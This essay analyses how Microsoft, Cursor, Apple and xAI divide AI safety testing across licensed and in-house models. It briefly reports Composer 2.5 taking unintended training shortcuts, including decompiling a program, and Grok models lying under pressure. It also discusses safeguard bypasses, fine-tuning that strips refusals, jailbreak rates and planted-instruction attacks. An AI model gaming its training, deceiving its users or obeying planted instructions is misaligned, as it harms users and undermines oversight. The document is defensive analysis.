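A reporting process can also fail when each company treats a problem as the other's. In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, used his own time to test Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He concluded that people could get around its safeguards and produce violent and sexual images.

Jones told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. By his account, OpenAI did not reply, so he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking it to withdraw DALL-E 3. He said Microsoft's lawyers then told him to delete the letter, which he did. In early 2024 he wrote to members of Congress, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board of directors.

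The companies disputed Jones's findings. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said much the same about its own filters. It said it had referred Jones to OpenAI because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had also passed on his feedback.

Sending a fault in DALL-E 3 to OpenAI was reasonable, since other companies' products used the same model. But Jones was also complaining about what customers could make with Microsoft's own product, and Microsoft could act on that without waiting for OpenAI. After his March letter became public, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had criticised.

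Microsoft now makes image models too. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes repeated safety tests and safeguards that cover both its MAI-Image models and Bing Image Creator, which uses them. Anyone who found a similar problem in an image from one of these models would have only Microsoft to report it to. Microsoft might not respond any better, but it could not blame another company's model.

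### Microsoft's own models and Anthropic's

Microsoft has its own family of models, called MAI (short for Microsoft AI). It also uses Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot, its workplace assistant. By July 2026, Microsoft had reportedly begun to replace both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in Excel and Outlook. Ghosh (2026) writes in *Microsoft Ditches ChatGPT, Claude* that the change is meant to lower operating costs and make Microsoft less dependent on other companies.

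This only partly fits the first of the five predictions. Microsoft did form a deep partnership with OpenAI as its products came to rely on OpenAI's models. But the theory predicts in-house production when a buyer is locked in to a supplier, and Microsoft does not seem to have been locked in for Excel and Outlook. By the time it brought the work in-house, it had two suppliers and could evidently swap one model for another inside the same application. Cost may be the simpler explanation.

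The terms for Claude have also changed. When Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025, customers used it under Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic processed their data outside Microsoft's systems. In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a "subprocessor", a contractor that handles data on Microsoft's behalf, and brought Claude under its own product terms. A customer whose data leaks can therefore go to Microsoft. But the subprocessor role concerns data protection, so the change does not settle which company must test how Claude behaves when Copilot gives it access to a customer's email.

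Owning the model gives Microsoft a kind of control that these contracts do not. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own AI, with a rule never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Hindustan Times' *Never resist correction, shutdown* (2026). Microsoft can train an MAI model to follow that code and test whether the training worked. It can add the same rules to a licensed model's system prompt, but the supplier has already trained that model to follow the supplier's own rules.

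### What the Frontier Governance Framework covers

Microsoft's main policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), does not normally apply to the models Microsoft buys from OpenAI and Anthropic. It "governs first party frontier model development", meaning the development of Microsoft's own models.

For those models, Microsoft starts with general benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, software engineering and tool use. If a model shows frontier-level ability, testers examine it directly for dangerous capabilities. They try to bring out everything it can do, for instance by training it further or connecting it to tools, and rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. A model that gives someone with a science education meaningful help in making and delivering a known biological weapon is rated high. Microsoft commits not to deploy a model until safeguards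 have brought every rating down to medium or low.

The scope has changed since Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the first version.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those it is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, such as the laws of the EU, California and New York |
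| Suppliers' models that Microsoft trains further | No separate rule | Only if the further training uses more than a third of the base model's computing |
| When Microsoft repeats the full assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to the model's risks |
| Dangers tracked | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation, with no thresholds yet for either |

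The new rule for repeating the assessment resembles Boeing's removal record, and it would have been a good rule for bought models too. But Microsoft has to screen a supplier's model only after a very large amount of extra training. If the supplier does not disclose its computing figures, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

Far less training can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues damaged Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals by training it on the Alpaca dataset. By a rough calculation from the amount of text involved, this took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train the base model. The comparison is a little unfair, since the framework is about dangerous capabilities, but refusals are among the safeguards that Microsoft counts when it decides whether a capable model is safe to deploy. A bought model could lose them without triggering the framework.

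Following Barzel's reasoning, one could reasonably argue that Microsoft need only test what it adds to a supplier's model, since OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models for these dangers.

Microsoft tests suppliers' models under a general programme that has no published danger ratings or thresholds for stopping a release. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), a team that uses a pre-trained model must study the available information about it, then identify, measure and manage the risks of its own application. According to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company's reviews and red-teaming covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service.

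Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Its specialist AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Judging by these figures, the specialists probably examine only a small fraction of what Microsoft releases, although the periods differ and one operation may cover several features. The company acknowledges that evaluating models one at a time works less well for products that combine several models and tools. This fits the third prediction, that missing tests will be mostly in the harness and the connections, though Microsoft does not say how often its reviews find such gaps.

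Newer rules cover other companies' AI applications that Microsoft's staff use. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a process that starts with the provider's documentation, then covers the risks of the particular use and monitoring after launch. Documentation is a sensible starting point, but what providers supply often lacks detail.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, argues that safety cannot be left to model developers alone, because developers, cloud providers and product makers see different risks and control different safeguards. It also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A government tester would have the authority that the joint board seems to have lacked, but only if the law counted a quiet test on search users in one country as a release.

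## Cursor's move from an open-weight base to a model built with its new owner

Cursor sells a coding assistant that runs models from several suppliers, including its own Composer series. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, built from one of Moonshot AI's open-weight models. By July it was developing models jointly with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, and in August SpaceX bought Cursor. The joint models came with far more published safety tests than Composer 2, but ownership may not explain the difference, because the first two came out before SpaceX had completed the purchase.

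### The unnamed base model

Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model. A developer called Fynn then noticed an internal identifier in Cursor's API responses that referred to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, and posted about it on X. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said Cursor would be clearer about the origins of future models.

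Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post and said that Cursor had an authorised commercial partnership to use the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the post.

The omission still mattered for safety. A customer's security team that did not know Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 could not look up Kimi's known faults. Anyone who found a new fault in Kimi had no reason to warn Cursor's customers.

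Most of the training was Cursor's own, though. Vice president Lee Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much computing as Moonshot, far more than the one-third of the original developer's computing at which Microsoft's framework would start to screen a bought model.

### How Cursor chose Kimi

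The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared three open-weight models. Cursor tested their coding knowledge with questions whose answers earlier Composer models had needed to look up. To test state tracking, it gave each model a file and a long series of edits, asked for the final version, and measured how far the result was from the correct text. It also measured how well the models predicted Cursor's private code, which they could not have seen in training.

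| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek's model won two of the three comparisons, but Cursor chose Kimi because it had strong general performance and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. None of the measures concerned safety.

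Cursor deliberately ignored tests of how well the base models worked as coding agents, because later training can change those abilities so much that early scores predict little. By the same reasoning, a company could sensibly skip refusal tests on a base model it was about to retrain heavily, provided it tested the finished model.

### What Cursor trained and tested

Cursor first trained Kimi to predict large amounts of text, mostly code, and then trained it briefly on example coding tasks. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each problem several times in a simulated Cursor session and the training strengthened whatever worked better. Cursor also rewarded good style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as making a to-do list and then abandoning it. Staff added further rewards when they noticed new problems, such as when the model began to leave long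 passages of its reasoning in code comments.

Fireworks ran the model while it made these attempts, and Cursor sent Fireworks updated weights after every training step. The technical report does not identify who hosts the finished model for customers. In Moonshot's 2025 checks of earlier Kimi models, Fireworks matched Moonshot's own service. That result is reassuring about tool calls but not about refusals.

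To contain the model during training, Cursor ran each attempt in a separate virtual machine and sent all internet traffic through a service that could block requests.

It also tested five kinds of behaviour in the finished model:

- how it handles ambiguous requests
- whether it follows instructions
- whether it avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question
- the quality of its code and comments
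- how it responds when the user interrupts

The tests of unwanted editing and interruptions are relevant to safety because an assistant that edits without permission or keeps going after the user objects could do damage. Cursor published no scores for any of the five tests, but it ran its evaluations with copies of its production software, so it was testing what customers would use.

The report contains no tests of whether Composer 2 would help with misuse, how dangerous its abilities were, or whether it would obey planted instructions. A planted instruction is text hidden in something the assistant reads, such as a comment in a downloaded file that tells it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Planted instructions are an obvious risk for Composer 2 because it can read files, search the web and run commands. The report's three appendices cover contributors, the choice of base model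 and an example coding task. Cursor's summary of the report (Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*) does not mention safety tests either, though Cursor may have run some privately.

Safety filters appear once in the results, in a note about competitors. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, OpenAI's filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor counted these as failures. Counting them this way is reasonable when measuring ability, but Cursor did not report whether Composer 2 had refused any tasks.

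An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 could have saved Cursor some work. The biology results would probably have applied to Composer 2 as well, since Cursor's extra training was mostly on code. The hacking results would have been less useful, because Cursor's training raised the Terminal-Bench score from 47.3% to 61.7%, and a model that gets much better at programming may also get better at attacking software.

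Cursor would have learned the most about refusals by sending the same harmful requests to Kimi and Composer 2, both in plain chat and in Cursor's own harness. Comparing the responses would have shown how much of any change came from the training and how much from the tools. Judging by Cartagena and Teixeira's API bill, this test need not have been expensive.

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi model, and this time Cursor named it in the announcement on its forum. Cursor also made Composer 2.5 the default in its product. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, noted that the model launched without a system card.

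Cursor did describe some odd behaviour from Composer 2.5's training. The model had found unintended shortcuts, according to the technology site i-SCOOP, and once took apart a compiled Java program to reconstruct another company's API. Cursor used monitoring tools to catch these cases, which its forum post called "genuinely fun examples". Customers might reasonably want to know how often the model would try something similar on their own systems, but they can't learn that from anecdotes about its training.

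### From partnership to purchase

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Cursor launches Composer 2 |
| April | Cursor and SpaceXAI announce a partnership to train models |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, trained with Cursor |
| 14 July | SpaceXAI publishes the Grok 4.5 model card |
| 12 August | The companies release Grok 4.6, with a model card |
| 14 August | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor |
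| 21 September | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.7 |
| 30 November | Cursor's product becomes Grok Build |

SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion shortly after going public, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue between the time the deal closed and the end of September, 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports.

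Cursor wanted computing power, and it said the deal would give it access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world. Dependence on Moonshot does not explain the purchase, because Cursor had compared three usable base models and could have switched to another one for its next version. This counts against the first prediction, that companies move in-house when they are locked in to a supplier.

The relationship with SpaceXAI fits Williamson's theory better. SpaceXAI trained the joint models partly on anonymised records of how people worked in Cursor, so each company's investment was suited to the other. Williamson would expect such a partnership to become closer, and within four months it had led to an acquisition.

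A company that joins one model supplier can lose access to others. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, presumably because a competitor now owned Cursor. It has since extended access without giving an end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). A company that loses its other suppliers has fewer replacements if its own model fails a safety test.

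### The Grok 4.6 card beside the Composer 2 report

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers most of the dangers missing from Cursor's report. In the table below, a dash means the document contains no such test.

| Test | Composer 2 | Grok 4.6 | Conditions for Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (CursorBench, different versions) | 61.3% | 70.8% | Cursor's harness |
| Known software flaws reproduced (CyberGym) | – | 79.7% | Grok Build harness, safeguards off |
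| Risky hacking requests it complied with (HackerBench) | – | 6.9% | Safeguards on, harness not named |
| Virology lab problems solved (VCT) | – | 67.4% | Safeguards off, harness not named |
| Biological weapons requests refused | – | 100% | Safeguards on, harness not named |
| Standard jailbreaks that worked | – | 0.04% | Safeguards on, harness not named |
| General harmful requests it complied with | – | 0.93% | Requests typical of consumer chat |
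| Avoiding unwanted edits | Tested, no score | – | – |
| Handling interruptions | Tested, no score | – | – |
| Resisting planted instructions | – | – | – |

CyberGym and VCT both test dangerous capabilities, so high scores on them are a cause for concern. SpaceXAI concluded that Grok 4.6's knowledge of biology and chemistry stayed below the safety thresholds in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). SpaceXAI did not print those thresholds beside the scores, so readers of the card cannot tell how close the model came to them.

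Turning the safeguards off makes a big difference to such tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) first gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0% on CyberGym because it had refused every task. Six days later SpaceXAI replaced this with 78.1%, a measure of the model's ability that used a result from Anthropic without safeguards where one was available.

Some of Grok 4.6's results were worse than its predecessor's. The share of jailbreaks that worked rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on the StrongREJECT test, though it fell from 0.73% to 0.04% for standard jailbreaks. The model also lied under pressure more often (1.9% of the time, up from 0.67%). SpaceXAI deserves credit for publishing these numbers.

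On HackerBench, Grok 4.6 complied with far fewer risky requests than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison, which complied with 23% to 36%. This result needs more caution because SpaceXAI wrote the test and uses it to adjust its own safeguards, which gives its models an advantage.

Outside testers have reached mixed conclusions about the joint models. SpaceXAI gave some evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and it reports that they confirmed its findings on hacking ability. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes tests by LatchBio in which Grok 4.6 was the best model at refusing disguised biological hazards while still doing routine work. However, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranked Grok 4.5 the easiest of four models to break. This ranking is compatible with the 0.73% success rate of SpaceXAI's own jailbreaks, since an attacker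 needs only one method that works.

### What was shown for Grok 4.6 inside Cursor

Cursor offered Grok 4.6 to all its users, but the card contains little evidence of how safely the model behaved in Cursor. SpaceXAI named the harness for four of its cyber and biology tests, and all four used Grok Build, which was then SpaceXAI's separate command-line coding agent. Only the CursorBench score came from Cursor's harness, and CursorBench measures coding ability.

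The general refusal tests used requests typical of consumer chat, but SpaceXAI had not yet put Grok 4.6 in its consumer apps. The model was available through coding agents, office software and APIs. SpaceXAI said the refusal results also applied to Grok Build but did not mention Cursor.

Rodríguez and colleagues found in experiments on open-weight models that refusals in chat poorly predicted refusals with tools. Grok 4.6 may be more consistent. Cursor could have found out by testing a few hundred harmful requests in its harness, and it already had a system for running tests in copies of its product.

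It is also unclear which filters protected Cursor's users. SpaceXAI adds filters for dangers such as biological weapons on "some deployment surfaces" but does not list those surfaces. The Grok 4.5 card implied that a filter for hacking and biology requests covered tool-using products in general, which may include Cursor. If Cursor lacked these filters, the refusal scores would overstate how well its users were protected.

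The virology results probably carry over to Cursor, though the model's hacking ability might be somewhat higher there if that harness suits it better.

SpaceXAI's cards no longer included some tests that would have been especially useful for a coding agent. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described earlier models as vulnerable to planted instructions and tested for this weakness. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) repeated most of the Grok 4 tests on a coding model. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) included AgentHarm, the benchmark Rodríguez and colleagues used to test how models with tools respond to harmful requests. Neither the Grok 4.5 nor the Grok 4.6 card reports AgentHarm results or a test of planted instructions. The Grok 4.5 card included a test of whether the model claims to have done work it hasn't (84% of its reports were fully true), but the Grok 4.6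 card did not.

These gaps partly support the third prediction, that most missing tests will be in the harness and the connections. But SpaceXAI and Cursor had trained the model together and were two days from completing the purchase, so poor access to each other's work seems unlikely to have caused the gaps.

The product has since changed again. Cursor kept its harness when it took the Grok Build name (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), and AlternativeTo reports that this harness now also runs the command-line tool. Grok Build's current customers are therefore not using the harness that SpaceXAI tested in August. A rule like Boeing's requirement to record removals would have covered this change.

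### Why ownership is hard to credit

SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards while Cursor was still a separate company. The coming purchase may have influenced them, since SpaceX had already exercised its option, but SpaceXAI's earlier practice is a simpler explanation. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The report came more than a month later. Within another week the company published a card with safety tests of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, a year before it owned Cursor. Its later cards came sooner after release. The news site Forkast criticised the launch of Grok 4.5 without a card, which followed six days later, and the Grok 4.6 card has the same date as the model's release.

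Cursor's safety reporting changed less. It released Composer 2.5 without a model card, even though it was already SpaceXAI's training partner. Its own post on the joint model, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, mentions the companies' "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing" but gives no safety scores. The extra detail came from SpaceXAI, which already published model cards.

The models and their customers also differed. Grok 4.6 belongs to a family with about 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with 1.04 trillion for Composer 2. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.6 through its API and several other companies' platforms, while Composer 2 was mainly a component of Cursor's own product. Under the second prediction, a supplier with many customers should test more thoroughly for dangers common to all of them, whether or not it owns one of those customers.

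SpaceXAI also had legal reasons to publish. Its framework on dangerous capabilities is dated 31 December 2025, just before California's SB 53 began requiring large frontier developers to publish one. Cursor may not have had the same duties when it released Composer 2.

Grok 4.7 offers a somewhat fairer comparison because it was the first joint model after the purchase and had the same publisher as Grok 4.6. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* points readers to an official card with safeguard evaluations, so publication continued under the new owner. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model allowed 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, about half of Grok 4.6's 6.9%. But SpaceXAI had also changed the base model, replaced the safeguards and switched to a new version of HackerBench, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change of ownership either.

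Ownership made it simpler to know where to report a fault. With Composer 2, a fault could have come from Moonshot's weights, Cursor's training or the company hosting the model, and at first customers did not know that Moonshot was involved. SpaceX owns both Grok 4.7 and the Grok Build harness, so if the model deletes a database there, the customer can report it to one company. But Grok Build also runs models from Anthropic, Google and others, and customers who choose one of those still depend on two companies to work out which one caused a problem.

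## Apple's models trained with Google's Gemini

Cursor began with a bought model and later became part of a company that trains its own. Apple moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 it trained the two main language models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. The smaller one ran on the device and learned partly by distillation from a larger teacher model, which Apple could test directly because it owned that model too. The larger one ran on servers, and Apple trained it from scratch (Apple, 2025). It was not among the best models. On MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, it scored 80%, compared with 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). In January 2026 Apple turned to Google for help.

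### What Apple got from Google

In a joint statement published by Google (2026), the companies announced a multi-year deal under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects several terms that the statement left out but news organisations reported. According to these reports, Apple would pay $1 billion a year under a cloud-computing contract, not a licence, and would fine-tune a 1.2-trillion-parameter version of Gemini adapted to Apple's servers. In March The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could distil smaller models from it. Its only source was an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the deal, according to the passage quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2026).

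By June the description had changed. Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told reporters that Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Both remarks appear in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*.

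All these statements could be true. A version of Gemini made only for Apple is not one that Google deploys to its customers, so Federighi's denial does not rule it out. "Based on" could mean that Apple's models began as copies of a Gemini network, that they learned from Gemini's outputs, or both. The plan may also have changed between January and June. The answer depends on whose network was the "common initial foundation" that Apple says all five models shared before they specialised. Apple has not said whether it was Google's or its own.

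Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, examined the larger on-device model without opening its files and found that it divides text using a vocabulary of 262,144 word fragments, the same size as that of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Apple's 2025 models used about 150,000. Developers normally fix the vocabulary before training starts, so Google's influence probably began earlier than the word "refined" suggests. The matching size doesn't prove that Apple started from Google's weights, because a company can adopt a vocabulary without them. A shared vocabulary also makes distillation easier, because the student model can copy the probability the teacher model gives each fragment as well as the finished text.

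The origin of Apple's base models affects what Apple needs to test, because in the distillation experiments described earlier, hidden traits passed much more easily between models with the same base.

### The five models

| Model | Main use | Who trained it | What came from Google | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Text tasks | Apple | Gemini outputs | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Voices, dictation and apps | Apple | Gemini outputs | Apple's more powerful devices |
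| AFM 3 Cloud | Fast server requests | Apple | Gemini outputs | Apple chips in Apple's data centres |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Making and editing images | Apple | Gemini outputs | Apple chips in Apple's data centres |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and acting through tools | Apple, possibly with Google | Unspecified technology | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres |

The third column is a simplification, because Apple's and NVIDIA's accounts don't explain who did what. Apple describes the training of all five models as its own work, done partly on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. NVIDIA describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google".

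Cloud Pro is the hardest of the five models to classify. Subramanya's remark about Gemini outputs covered the other four, and he described Cloud Pro separately as similar in quality to Google's best models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled all five, which goes further than Subramanya's quoted words. Cloud Pro could be a large student model or a customised Gemini. The distinction matters most for Cloud Pro because it is the most capable of the five and Apple built it to take actions.

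Apple has not said which Gemini models it used as teachers for the other four, or whether the teachers' outputs included refusals or other safety examples.

### Safety disclosures before and after the deal

Apple's 2025 documents describe a fairly broad testing programme. Apple assessed both the models and every feature that used them before release. It wrote test sets of sensitive material for tasks such as summarising and brainstorming, and further sets for the risks of particular features. People inside and outside the company and automated graders assessed the answers. Red-teamers then looked for problems specific to each region.

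| | 2025 documents | June 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive content | 6 categories, 58 subcategories | Mentioned, without numbers |
| Unsafe material removed from training data | Yes | – |
| Safety test sets | For models and for individual features | – |
| Graders of safety tests | Staff, outsiders and automated graders | – |
| Safety comparison with other companies' models | Described, no results | – |
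| Human red-teaming | Across features and regions | Across regions |
| Filters trained for different languages | Yes | Yes |
| Planted instructions | Named as a risk | – |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | – | – |
| Safety scores | – | – |

Apple's June 2025 announcement already contained nearly everything in the middle column except the numbers of categories, so the extra room in a technical report explains little of the difference.

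Apple promised a fuller technical report on the new models "later this summer". The previous year's report came out on 17 July, about a month after the announcement. The new models reached the public in the autumn, but no report seems to have appeared by early December. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced, so he assembled one from Apple's statements and his own measurements.

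Apple published quality scores in June. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and preferred the old model on 8.7%. Apple also scored how natural the new voices sounded (4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87). It reported "significant progress" on safety but gave no figures. The models were still in development, so the quality scores may not match the versions that customers received.

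The missing discussion of planted instructions worries me more than the missing category counts. In 2025 Apple acknowledged that its models could be vulnerable to them. An attack on the 2026 system could do much more harm, because its System Orchestrator software can draw on a user's personal content, what is on the screen and actions inside apps. An email could contain hidden text telling Siri to forward the user's messages. Apple may have tested for this, but customers can't tell from the announcement.

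Apple disclosed less, but it may have repeated all its 2025 tests and may still publish the results. Google also can't be blamed for every gap. Neither year's documents describe tests of whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, so that omission predates the deal.

### Whether Google's safety tests apply

Google publishes evaluations of its Gemini models, but Apple has not said which of these models it used as teachers, so readers don't know which evaluations to consult.

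Even the right Gemini test results would be little help in predicting refusals, because Apple did its own reinforcement learning and added its own filters, either of which could make a model refuse more or less often than Gemini. The results would be more useful for dangerous capabilities. Core has only 3 billion parameters and is unlikely to contain more biology knowledge than the far larger Gemini model used to train it, so Gemini's score is a rough upper limit for Core's. Cloud Pro may be about as dangerous as Gemini if it is about as capable, so a worrying result for Gemini would be a good reason to run the full tests on Cloud Pro. Apple's red-teamers could also start by testing for Gemini's known faults.

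Apple's compression is another reason not to borrow results. In 2025 Apple stored the on-device model's weights in 2 bits each instead of 16. The model's MMLU score fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and Apple published no refusal scores before or after. Core Advanced seems to use similar compression, since Simon found its 20 billion parameters in a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about 2 bits per parameter. Kadadekar's experiments on small models showed that quality scores can stay steady after compression while refusals collapse. Apple's models may hold up better because Apple simulates the compression during training so that they can adapt to it, but only tests on the compressed version would show whether they do.

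### Privacy promises that outsiders can check

Apple has been far more specific about privacy. Its server system, Private Cloud Compute, is supposed to process a request without keeping it or showing it to anyone, including Apple. Running Cloud Pro in Google's data centers made that promise harder to keep. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the companies try to keep it.

A phone trusts a server only if the server can prove that it is running software Apple has approved. Apple promised to publish that software for researchers to inspect, and it keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For components that an attacker could use to steal data, the proof relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to fake it. Researchers can study live servers through Apple's bug bounty programme. Google Cloud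 says that Google offers an open-source version of the software that runs underneath Apple's. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

These checks have limits. Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that knowing where a model runs doesn't show which apps' data an assistant combines, what it remembers or what its actions reveal. They graded public documents about four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft on a scale from 0 to 3. All four got a 1 for limiting which data a system can use and a 1 for keeping data from different contexts apart. Chung and Badhe work at Google, but they gave Google's system the same grades as Apple's.

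Even so, an outside researcher can check a good part of Apple's privacy promise, but has no published refusal rate for Cloud Pro to compare with the rate they measure. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a server can prove which program it is running, while tests can only estimate how often a model will refuse. But Apple could publish the estimates and some of the test questions, as Moonshot did for hosts of its Kimi models.

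The privacy system could also help with safety. If the server's proof covers the model's weights as well as the software, it confirms that users are getting the model Apple tested. Customers of the resellers described earlier had no such assurance.

This privacy makes monitoring harder, though. If Cloud Pro deletes the wrong files, Apple may have no server record of what the user asked. Apple relies heavily on feedback that users choose to send. It may get more from volunteers, since MacRumors found a setting in Apple TV test software that would let Apple collect people's conversations with Siri. I think the privacy is probably worth the added difficulty for a personal assistant, but harder monitoring makes testing before release more important.

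### What Apple can test and fix

Apple is in a better position to test its whole product than Microsoft was with OpenAI's models. It controls the final training, the filters, the harness and the device. It also designed the chips that run four of the five models, and it controls the software for the fifth. If The Information's source is right, Apple could also run its own tests on the Gemini model it used to train its own.

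Apple adapts its on-device model to particular jobs with small sets of extra weights called adapters, and Simon found 135 use cases listed in its catalogue. Training an adapter can change which requests the model refuses, so testing only the base model is not enough. Apple tested every feature in 2025, which would address this problem if it still does so. Apple no longer lets outside developers train adapters for the model. Simon counts this as a loss of control for developers, but it also removes modified versions that Apple could not have tested.

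Apple can fix many faults without Google. On a Mac, two small safety models run separately from the main model, and Simon notes that Apple can update them without changing the main model. In 2025 Apple kept a list of terms for special handling, so that a slur might trigger a warning in a writing tool or stop an emoji from being created. A user who finds a fault can report it to Apple.

Apple and Google's joint statement does not mention safety testing or incidents, and the June announcements do not assign responsibility for a safety failure, though the companies' contract may. Suppose Google discovers that a Gemini model used to train Apple's models gives dangerous medical advice. Google can correct Gemini, but Apple's models may have learned the same advice and would keep giving it until Apple retrained them or filtered it out. Neither company has said whether Google would have to tell Apple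 about the problem.

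## Grok's image generator, first licensed and then built in-house

xAI has tried both arrangements for the same feature. In August 2024 its chatbot, Grok, began making images with another company's model, and four months later xAI replaced that model with its own. By the end of 2025, when users were asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, xAI owned the image model, the chatbot and X, the social network where the results appeared. Microsoft never had that much control over Bing Chat, so the case is a good test of the claim that building in-house improves coverage.

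### FLUX.1

The licensed model was FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, a German startup that had launched about two weeks earlier. It turned written descriptions into pictures, and paying X subscribers could use it through Grok.

Users soon made pictures of Barack Obama taking cocaine and Mickey Mouse on a killing spree, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s AI Image Generator Will Make Pictures of Almost Anything* (2024). Fortune (2024) thought the lack of guardrails was deliberate. Grok reportedly barred nudity, but its exact rules were not public, according to GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* X did not comment on the missing safeguards, according to heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*. Heise online expected any trouble with regulators to fall on xAI and X.

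Black Forest Labs seems to have said little about safeguards either. *Meet Black Forest Labs* (2024), a TechCrunch article, described the startup as apparently sympathetic to Musk's approach. Black Forest Labs offered FLUX.1 under several licences, some open, so outsiders could test the model separately from Grok. They could have sent the same prompts to both to work out which restrictions xAI had added. Outsiders could not make this comparison with xAI's own model, which launched only on X.

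xAI had also chosen a supplier that suited the product it wanted. OpenAI's DALL-E barred pictures of politicians, so Grok might have been more restrained if xAI had licensed that instead.

### Aurora and Grok Imagine

xAI announced its replacement, Aurora, in xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024). It had trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet, and it promoted the model's realistic portraits. It also said that users would soon be able to edit their own pictures. The announcement did not mention safety testing. In one of xAI's promotional comparisons, Google's and OpenAI's generators refused to draw Musk, as The Decoder (2024) pointed out. xAI was apparently advertising the absence of a refusal.

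Image editing widened the range of people who could be harmed. A model that works from text alone can draw a recognisable person only if it learned that face in training, which mostly means famous people. With an editing model, a user needs only one photograph of a person, and so can target anyone who has ever posted one.

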